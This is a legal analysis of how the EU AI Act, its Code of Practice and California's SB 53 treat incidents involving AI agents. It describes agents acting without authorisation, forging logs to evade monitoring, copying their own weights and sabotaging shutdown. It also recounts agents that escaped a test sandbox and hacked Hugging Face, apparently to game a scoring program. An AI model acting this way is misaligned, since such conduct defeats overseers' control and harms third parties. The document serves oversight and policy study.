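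Authorities can already investigate AI systems under Article 79, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Its wording covers AI systems in general, so an authority that read about a dangerous office agent in a newspaper could evaluate it now. But the duties to notify authorities of risks under Articles 20 and 26 cover only high-risk systems and do not yet apply. The Act also sets few requirements for ordinary office agents, so the authority might find little non-compliance to correct.

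Article 73 applies if the emails have worse consequences. Suppose former employers mention sick leave or pregnancy in their replies, and the agent lowers the scores of 600 applicants as a result. That would be large-scale discrimination, which the Commission's draft guidance treats as a serious incident. The agent had no authorisation to send the 40 harmless emails either.

### Whether human oversight suits agents

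Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight in Article 14(4) is achievable for agents. They think it assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to stop the agent or reverse its actions. Agents can work faster than people can follow and may pass tasks to other agents, and even specialists only partly understand how agents reach decisions. An emergency switch with set triggers requires someone to anticipate those triggers, which is difficult when the agent meets new situations. An agent may also take steps that cannot be reversed. Constant supervision would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

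The start-up must help the supermarket's staff understand the agent's output and limitations, but it licensed the underlying model from a laboratory. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the laboratory does not have to disclose enough detail for the start-up to do this. The start-up might be able to show that the agent wrote to former employers but not explain why.

Their criticism of the deployer's duties is less persuasive. They argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures that providers specify, because the general duty to follow the instructions does not clearly cover setting up complex oversight. But Perez notes that under Article 13(3)(d) the instructions must include those measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions when using the system. Article 26(3) also preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose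 of implementing" the provider's oversight measures. That suggests the supermarket must implement the measures but may choose how. The Act could have been much clearer about this, and a deployer wanting to save money could still argue that it need not implement them.

Perez also criticizes the Act, but *The Law of Stop* contains the best reply to the claim that people cannot control agents. A model's output becomes an action only when the program running the model carries it out. When the recruitment agent's model produces a request to send an email, conventional software with access to the account sends it. Someone can revoke that access or close the account whatever the model produces, without understanding its reasoning or matching its speed. The start-up could also have allowed the software to send mail only to applicants' addresses, and the agent could not then have emailed the former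 employers.

This approach fits the Act reasonably well. Recital 73, which Perez quotes, refers to built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". Article 14 doesn't require a person to watch every step, so people could set the limits, let automatic monitors check the agent's behaviour, and investigate the alerts.

Experiments on shutdown also support using controls outside the model. Perez cites research by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. These situations were artificial, and the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic scenarios. Even so, a provider that relied on the model to obey a written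 command to stop would take a considerable risk.

External controls can fail too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped a test environment meant to contain them. Such controls are also better at preventing foreseen actions than at revealing unforeseen ones. The start-up would block emails to former employers only if it had thought to restrict outgoing mail, and the agent might next improvise with a different tool. Perez's reply therefore answers the objection about stopping agents better than the one about understanding them.

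Some evidence supports requiring providers to build in a way to stop the system. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents from a public database and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of these. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but did not happen, people usually lacked the technical capacity to stop the system if it was agentic or the harm was physical. In most of the others, they lacked the legal authority.

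Article 14 does little to establish who has legal authority to stop an AI system. Perez objects that the Act requires a stop button without settling who may order its use or on what evidence, and that it gives no public authority power over the button. The people and organisations that can intervene are connected only by "a chain of notifications", and none of them has to confirm that the system has stopped.

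Perez proposes three changes to make deployers' knowledge count for more:

- Deployers would have access to the provider's documented testing and validation procedures.
- Serious incidents would go to the provider and the market surveillance authority at the same time.
- Credible evidence from a deployer that a system may need to be stopped would trigger an evaluation under Article 79 and a reasoned decision within a fixed period.

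At present the deployer tells the provider first. Notifying the provider and the authority at the same time might save only a day or so, since the deployer must already act immediately, but the authority would hear the supermarket's account before the start-up could influence it. The authority would also receive some reports that the start-up could have cleared up with a phone call. The change would not be radical, because Article 26 already requires deployers to notify both the provider or distributor and the authority of a risk, in no set order.

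Simultaneous notice would apply only to serious incidents, so it would not cover the 40 harmless emails. The right to an evaluation and a reasoned decision could help if the supermarket chose to send its evidence to the authority, but the supermarket would have little commercial reason to send it.

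## Article 55: serious incidents involving general-purpose models

Article 55 matters more than Article 73 for today's agents because its reporting duty applies to the model inside the agent, whatever people use the agent for. The duty is also in force, whereas Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and no system yet counts as high-risk.

Suppose a clinic uses a general office agent to answer its email. To clear a backlog, the agent cancels a week of appointments without permission, and a patient who misses a check-up ends up in intensive care. Article 73 would not apply even in 2028, because the agent's provider never offered it for medical use. But if the agent runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's developer may have to report the injury to the AI Office under Article 55. If the agent runs on a less advanced model, neither article requires a report.

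Few companies have this duty. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's voluntary code for these providers assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. These providers' models can run many agents, so a provider may have to report incidents at businesses it has never dealt with.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (European Union, 2024). A provider that reports an incident promptly but keeps no proper record of it could therefore breach the article. The listed harms are the same four as under Article 73, so an unsanctioned action that causes none of them does not require a report.

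### A definition written for AI systems

Article 3(49), which the European Commission quotes in its draft guidance on Article 73, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI system". Article 55 applies to providers of models, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. Under a strict reading, a model provider would have to report only when a system containing its model had an incident or malfunctioned.

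The strict reading excludes few incidents involving agents, because a model can act only through the software that carries out its output, and the two together make up an AI system. Even a makeshift agent that a laboratory assembles for a test is such a system. Pustozerova and colleagues trace the Act's concept of an AI system to a definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. That definition covers machine-based systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", and it does not require a finished product. There is a separate dispute over whether Article 55 covers models that a provider has not released. Commentators also disagree about OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch considers the incident reportable, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required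 a report.

The mismatch matters more when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. If an intruder copies them from a laboratory's server, no AI system need have malfunctioned, and any harm may come months later, when somebody runs the copy. Recital 115 supports a wider reading because it refers to the "development or use" of the model causing a serious incident, but a recital can only help interpret the Act, not add a duty to it.

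The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem in practice. Under Commitment 9, companies that sign the Code report an incident if "the involvement of their model" led to it directly or indirectly. The glossary defines "model" to include versions with access to tools and versions with few or no safety measures, which would cover an experimental agent inside a laboratory. The Commission's reporting template follows the same approach. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template to 4 November 2025 and reports that its fields match the information the Code requires.

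Neither document can change the Act, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A provider accused of failing to report could still argue that no AI system was involved, but this defence would be weak if the model was running an agent.

Model providers also have less guidance from the Commission on the four harms. The Commission says its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports under Article 55. The AI Office may well borrow from it, since both articles use the same definition. But a provider cannot safely assume that the draft's "large scale" filter for infringements of fundamental rights applies to its reports.

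### How a laboratory finds out

The clinic knows about the cancelled appointments, and the company that sells the office agent may hear of them, but the laboratory may see only the requests to its model and the model's answers.

Under the Code, signatories look for incidents in outside sources, such as media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also help users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report incidents, either to the signatory or to the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes this as enabling outsiders to report "through clear channels". That slightly overstates the commitment, because "if available" allows for a signatory having no direct channel.

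A local newspaper might report the patient's injury, but it probably would not report a harmless login with a borrowed password. The clinic does not have to tell the laboratory about either event, because the Act requires deployers to inform providers only when the system is high-risk. Commitment 9 makes it easier for the clinic to volunteer the information, but the Code binds only its signatories.

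### What the report contains

The Code lists nine items of information, seven of which belong in the initial report. In the clinic's case, the laboratory would give the dates, the patient's injury, the chain of events from the clinic's instructions to the missed check-up, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It would also state what it had done or planned to do in response, and any action it recommended to the authorities.

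The remaining two items can come later. One is a root cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failure of the safety measures. The other is any related pattern the laboratory has found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses.

The nine items do not include whether anyone had authorised the agent's action. The chain of events would often reveal this, because it is hard to explain the cancelled appointments without mentioning what the clinic told the agent to do. But the AI Office could not easily find or count the reports that involved unsanctioned actions. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a full description of an agent routinely includes its permissions, and they want incident reports to follow the whole sequence of steps the agent took. They mainly discuss attacks on agents, but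 suggest that their way of describing an agent could also work for incidents that an agent causes. A field for permissions would be a small addition to the Commission's template.

Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and record what they do not yet know. The initial report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks, which may be before an injured person has recovered.

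According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template lacks a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This minor flaw could confuse an office that receives several reports about one incident.

A signatory may put several similar serious incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. This rule does not make a series of minor events reportable.

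Signatories keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The Code recognises that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and that much of it may be gone by the time a company learns what happened. Signatories are therefore meant to start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this with notices of personal data breaches, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. A company that doubts the principle will hold has a reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

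### Near misses

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a receptionist had noticed the cancellations and restored the appointments in time, the event would have been a near miss and the laboratory would not have had to file an incident report.

The AI Office could still learn of the near miss in two ways. First, the laboratory might later report a serious incident and include the near miss as part of a pattern. Second, if near misses indicate that a model's risks are probably no longer acceptable, the signatory must reassess its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks. It must then give the AI Office any updated version within five business days of confirming it, with a changelog that explains why the framework changed.

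One restored calendar is very unlikely to lead to a new framework. A series of agents escaping from test environments might, but the signatory first judges whether its existing framework is still adequate. If it decides that it is, it has no update to send.

### Break-ins that do no lasting damage

The Code sets a deadline for initial reports of "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Exfiltration means access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. Since access is enough, a model that opened its own weights without permission but copied nothing could meet the definition.

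Cybersecurity breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). Suppose a furniture shop asks an agent to compare competitors' prices. The agent finds a flaw in a rival's server, uses it to read the price database, and does nothing else. The rival repairs the flaw the next day and loses nothing.

Under the Act alone, the model's provider probably does not have to report this. Nobody was hurt, every service kept running, and no property was damaged. The provider might have to report it if the database contained customers' names and addresses, because the agent might then have infringed data protection law, which is enough to require a report on a literal reading of the Act.

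The Code is less clear. A signatory could argue that this part only sets deadlines for events that already count as serious incidents. The reference to cybersecurity breaches would then just set an earlier deadline when a hack caused, say, serious harm to property. The glossary supports this argument because it gives priority to the Act's definitions.

The better reading is that a signatory should report a serious breach even if none of the four harms has followed. The Code sets separate deadlines for those harms and lists the breach alongside them as another outcome a model can lead to. A theft of model weights usually hurts nobody on the day it happens, so a short deadline for reporting it would make little sense if the company first had to wait for an injury. The Code also states that it should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

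On either reading, the breach must be "serious", a word the Code does not define. Counting every cyberattack as a serious breach would cover far too much, although the Code's glossary might suggest that reading, because it defines whatever follows "including" as the minimum that a term covers. Under an international standard that Pustozerova and colleagues follow, even an attempt to gain unauthorised access is an attack, so an agent that tried a colleague's password once would then have carried out a serious breach.

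It would be more sensible to judge the break-in by what it shows about the model. An agent that can find and exploit a flaw in a stranger's server could do great damage elsewhere, even if it did none this time. By that test, the break-in at the rival furniture shop is serious and the single password attempt is not.

A careful signatory would therefore report the break-in. The Commission might not be able to fine a signatory that didn't, because the fine would have to be based on a breach of the Act, and the signatory could argue that none of the Act's four harms had occurred.

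### What binds a company that has not signed

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. According to act legal, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider this Code adequate for that purpose. However, the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory with every procedure in place could still breach Article 55 if, for example, it wrongly decided that its model had nothing to do with the patient's injury.

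The main signatories Soares lists are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter contains Commitment 9. Meta has not signed.

Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers that don't sign may show compliance by other appropriate methods. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, infers from those requests that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

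If Meta provides a model with systemic risk, it must therefore report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Code's deadlines, required report contents and five-year retention period do not bind it. The AI Office might still use them as a benchmark when judging whether Meta's own methods are adequate. In the furniture shop case, Meta would have a stronger argument than OpenAI for not reporting, because it has not committed to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and could rely on the Act's four harms alone.

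### Dates, powers and fines

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2025. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

The Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus's delay to the high-risk rules did not directly affect them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Its main powers, exercised through the AI Office, are to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability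 in the EU, according to Mondaq.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, so concealing an incident when the AI Office asks about it could itself be a breach.

The office sent its first requests in late August 2026 (on the 24th according to Mätzler, the 29th according to Mondaq). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Some requests concerned how companies monitor their models after release, which affects whether they would notice an agent's unsanctioned action.

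In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major penalties in the first year. The AI Office has limited staff. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which considered the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has since added 38 staff to the office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

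With so few people, the office will depend partly on others to tell it when a provider has failed to report. Help Net Security describes an anonymous tool for whistleblowers with a professional connection to the provider, such as engineers and contractors. Under Article 89(2), companies that build systems on a model, such as the firm that sells the office agent, can also complain that the model's provider has breached the incident-reporting duty, but they must identify themselves.

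Because the clinic only uses the agent, it could not use that channel. Nor could it use the AI Office's general complaints tool, which excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The clinic could still tell the AI Office about the patient's injury, but it would have no formal way to complain that the laboratory had failed to report it.

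## SB 53: the four kinds of critical safety incident

Like Article 55, SB 53 puts the duty to report on the company that made the model, whatever its customers use the agent for. The reportable events differ, and most are narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if it leads to a death or bodily injury
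- any harm done when a catastrophic risk materializes
- "loss of control" of a frontier model that kills or injures someone
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days before the bill passed, says the bill's backers responded to opposition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office recommends expanding incident reporting.

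New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Illinois has a related law, SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects that all three states' laws cover.

### Stolen weights and loss of control

SB 53's rule on model weights could apply whether an intruder, an employee or the model itself gains access to them. Suppose a laboratory's research agent copies its own weights to a rented server so that its job can continue during maintenance. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the copying alone could be a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, this rule would require a report only if the copying led to death or injury, for example because a criminal found the copy and used it to disable a hospital's equipment.

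SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as occurring when models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". That description would fit the clinic's office agent that cancelled a week of appointments without permission, after which a patient ended up in intensive care. The model's developer could reply that the clinic never lost control, because a receptionist could have switched the agent off at any time. The developer's reading is closer to ordinary usage, since "loss of control" suggests a system that people cannot stop. But SB 53 provides that courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to keep the government informed of emerging risks.

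The developer might also dispute causation. SB 53 refers to loss of control "causing" an injury and does not include the AI Act's words "directly or indirectly". The patient in the clinic case fell ill because of a missed check-up.

California's threshold for injury is lower than the EU's, since any bodily injury is enough, whereas the AI Act requires serious harm to health. If a warehouse robot running on a frontier model escaped its operators' control and bruised a worker's arm, the developer would have to report it to Cal OES, but the bruise would be too minor to count as serious harm under the AI Act.

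### Catastrophic risk

Two of the four kinds depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things.

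One catastrophic risk covered by SB 53 is that a frontier model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is usually misuse, because a person asks for the help.

Another is acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The comparison with a human avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime, but leaves open how to treat intent, which those crimes usually require. This part of the definition does not apply if an engineer is following an agent's attack and could step in, though a monitoring screen that nobody looks at probably isn't "meaningful" oversight.

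The last is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which covers an agent that evades restrictions set by either its developer or a customer. An agent that bypasses its user's spending limit and loses $4 million has evaded control, but the incident involves no catastrophic risk unless the loss could foreseeably have exceeded $1 billion.

SB 53 counts intangible property, so the destruction of data could count toward the $1 billion threshold. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not. The European Commission's draft guidance leaves unclear whether the destruction of data counts under its own property test.

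The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The last exclusion should rarely help the developer of an agent. Agents can act only through other software, but the model usually chooses the agent's steps, and that is a material contribution to what follows.

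It is less clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Suppose an agent attacks a payment network and does $200 million of damage, but could easily have done $2 billion. The developer would argue that the risk was of a billion-dollar loss, which did not occur. Others could argue that the dangerous event happened and caused "harm", for which the legislature set no minimum amount. The developer's reading is more natural, because a risk materializes when the feared outcome happens. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, calls the threshold exceptionally high for a basic, low-cost reporting requirement.

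### The deception category

Suppose a laboratory uses an agent in-house to speed up its training code. The agent breaks into a cloud company to get more computing power. The company runs emergency systems for several large hospitals, and the agent gains the ability to shut all of those systems down. It then forges entries in the laboratory's activity log so that the monitoring software shows it waiting for a job to finish. An engineer discovers this a week later, before anything has gone wrong at the hospitals.

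Nobody has been hurt, but the laboratory would very probably have to report the incident. The deception category covers only incidents that meet all five of its conditions.

| Condition | How this agent meets it | An action that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques | It forges log entries | An agent breaks into the same company against instructions but logs every step truthfully |
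| It uses them against the frontier developer | The forged log misleads the laboratory that made the model | A shop's agent falsifies the shop's accounts and misleads only the shop |
| It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | The forged entries prevent an alert | An agent tells the laboratory it has finished a literature search when it has read half the papers |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The agent is doing ordinary work | Researchers set up a dummy monitor to see whether an agent will trick it, and it does |
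| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | While hidden from its developer, the agent could have cut off several hospitals | An agent forges an entry to hide that it ran an hour over its computing allowance |

**Deceptive techniques.** An agent that openly ignores its instructions does not meet this condition, however dangerous its action. The hospitals would have been in the same danger if the agent had kept an honest log. One reason to treat the cases differently is that a forged log defeats the developer's monitoring, whereas the developer can see and correct an open breach if somebody reads the log in time.

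Omissions, such as an agent leaving the break-in out of its summary, are harder to classify. The word "techniques" suggests something more active, like forging a record or disguising a command. But if the laboratory required the agent to list every outside connection and the agent left out only the forbidden one, the list would be false, and the omission would be hard to distinguish from forgery.

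**The deception must be against the developer.** The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that blocks bots. When the person asked whether it was a bot, the model claimed to be a human with impaired vision. It deceived that person rather than OpenAI, so the incident would not meet this requirement.

The same condition excludes most agents that mislead the businesses using them. The definition of catastrophic risk covers evading the control of a "developer or user", but the deception category covers only deception of the developer. A customer's agent could still qualify if it also misled the developer, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces to get past the developer's misuse filter. When a developer runs its own agents, it is also the user, so the condition is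 much easier to meet. The category is therefore likely to apply mainly to developers' internal use of agents.

**Controls or monitoring.** The deception must be aimed at getting around the developer's safeguards. The model's pattern of behaviour can be good evidence of that purpose, without proof of what it wanted in any deeper sense. If it altered only the entries that would have triggered an alert, the purpose is fairly obvious. An unsuccessful attempt could also count, because the legislature required the use of deceptive techniques "to subvert" the safeguards and did not add that they must work. However, a forgery that the monitor catches at once is weaker evidence of increased risk.

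**Outside an evaluation.** This exemption lets developers test for deception without reporting every time a test elicits it. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". If an agent forged its logs during a test of its hacking skills, the exemption would not apply unless the test was also meant to provoke deception. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test. LawAI concludes that the break-in fits none of the other three kinds of incident, but thinks it may meet some conditions of this one. Mission Local reported that a Cal OES official told a hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

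The exemption is harder to apply when researchers invite an agent to trick a dummy monitor and the agent also tricks the real one watching the experiment. A developer could argue that the exemption applies because the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. The better reading is that it covers only the deception the researchers set out to provoke. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting a real failure of its safeguards because it occurred during a test.

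**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the most demanding condition. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring will usually also be "evading the control of its frontier developer", which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. There must also be a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale in that definition. The hospital case meets this requirement because of what the agent could have shut down. Hiding an hour of extra computing does not, although the same behavior in a more capable model might be alarming.

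SB 53 does not state what the risk must have increased from. It makes more sense to compare the risk with what it would have been if the model had not deceived its developer than with the developer's own earlier assessment. If the earlier assessment were the baseline, the most pessimistic companies would have the least to report, because a company that had already predicted that its models would sometimes deceive it could argue that a new case demonstrated no increase.

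The developer makes this judgement first, but the safety framework that a large frontier developer must publish partly constrains it. The framework describes the developer's thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If the developer had already found that a model crossed its threshold for cyberattacks, it would struggle to argue that the model's concealed hacking was immaterial.

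### Who must report and who may

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. It has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell Cal OES, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an agent runs on one of the developer's smaller models, SB 53 only encourages a report, even for an incident the developer would have to report if the agent ran on a frontier model.

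A start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model does not normally become a frontier developer. The computing used for the original training counts towards the size of the model, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the 10^26 threshold. Businesses and individuals who merely run agents have no duty to report. SB 53 also does not require them to tell the developer what happened, whereas the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to do so after a serious incident. The clinic could therefore choose not to tell the developer about its cancelled appointments, and the developer might never discover that it had an incident to report.

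The clinic could choose to report, because SB 53 lets any member of the public do so. This follows a recommendation by the governor's expert working group to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users (quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers and the public can report confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

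Outsiders are well placed to report injuries but not deception. The cloud company in the hospital case might detect the break-in, but it could not see the laboratory's forged log. The laboratory's own staff are the most likely to know about that. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the reporting law, and they must tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include Cal OES, so an engineer who used the portal might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An amendment removed contractors from SB 53's protection.

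The legislature defined a critical safety incident more broadly for these employees. The definition covers smaller general-purpose models, and a theft of model weights can qualify if it damages property. The broader definition protects more staff without expanding what the developer must report.

### What the report contains and who sees it

Cal OES's reporting mechanism must include four items:

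- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain statement of what happened
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model

This is much less than the nine items in the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 does not specifically require the name of the model, the cause of the incident or whether anyone had authorised the action. In the hospital case, the laboratory would have to mention the forged log to explain why the incident qualified. But after an injury, it could write that it had lost control of a model without describing the model's instructions. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they do not have to.

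Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The legislature and the governor will receive information instead, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The annual anonymized summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it would leave out any unreviewed report from the public.

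A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Both figures are well below the AI Act's maximum for large providers.

Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty does not apply to them, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains. A laboratory with annual revenue of $300 million could ignore a reportable deception without risking a fine under SB 53. Other laws may still apply to a developer's conduct. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition in the Attorney General's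 November 2026 lawsuit over the break-in.

Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own safety frameworks, which must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require a company to promise in its framework that it will notify Cal OES whenever an agent evades monitoring, but a company that made this promise would have to keep it even when the incident fell outside the statutory definition.

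### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do so every three months, unless they give Cal OES another reasonable schedule in writing. They submit the summaries through the same portal as incident reports.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the state wants at least the summaries because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, and the public transparency reports cover only released models.

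Summaries of risk assessments are the most promising route in SB 53 for information about harmless unsanctioned actions, because an assessment can cover risks that have not led to any incident. A large developer's framework must also address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. Suppose a laboratory's coding agents logged in with borrowed passwords 30 times in one quarter, did no damage and hid nothing. None of the logins would be a critical safety incident. But a careful risk assessment would include them as evidence of how the agents behave when they encounter a restriction, and the summary might then mention them.

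It might equally leave the logins out. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment, not a list of events, and sets no minimum for its contents. The laboratory could write that it had considered the risk of agents bypassing access controls and judged it low. If the laboratory never connected the logins with catastrophic risk, the assessment itself might not include them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would limit how far the laboratory could play down a serious pattern. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

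The summaries also cover only internal use, so they would not include the actions of customers' agents unless the laboratory saw the same behaviour in its own agents. Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff who specifically need the information. SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES to share incident reports with the legislature and other agencies, but it has no such provision for these summaries, and the annual report on critical safety incidents does not have to use them. If the 30 logins appeared in a summary, a few officials at Cal OES might be the only people outside the company to learn of them.

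## How California applied SB 53 to the agent break-ins of 2026

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A Cal OES official told legislators that the break-in did not have to be reported. Evidence published later weakens that conclusion on deception, but much less on catastrophic risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

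In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking and switched off the filters that protect its public products in order to measure their full ability. The agents worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

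Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and then a way onto the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data and many more credentials. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports on an inquiry by two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

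OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the test's answers. The outside investigators concluded that most of the agents were instead looking for details of how the automated scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

Either way, the attack was unsanctioned. OpenAI had told the agents to break into practice targets, but nobody had told them to break into another company. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board and treated that as permission, although an agent has no authority to give it on its developer's behalf. Other agents declined to take part. A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Nobody had asked for those steps either, but they may have protected Hugging Face and its users.

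Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and had informed law enforcement.

The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI investigated after one of its security alerts on 19 July, and the next day it connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. The company publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. It later disclosed that, as early as late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

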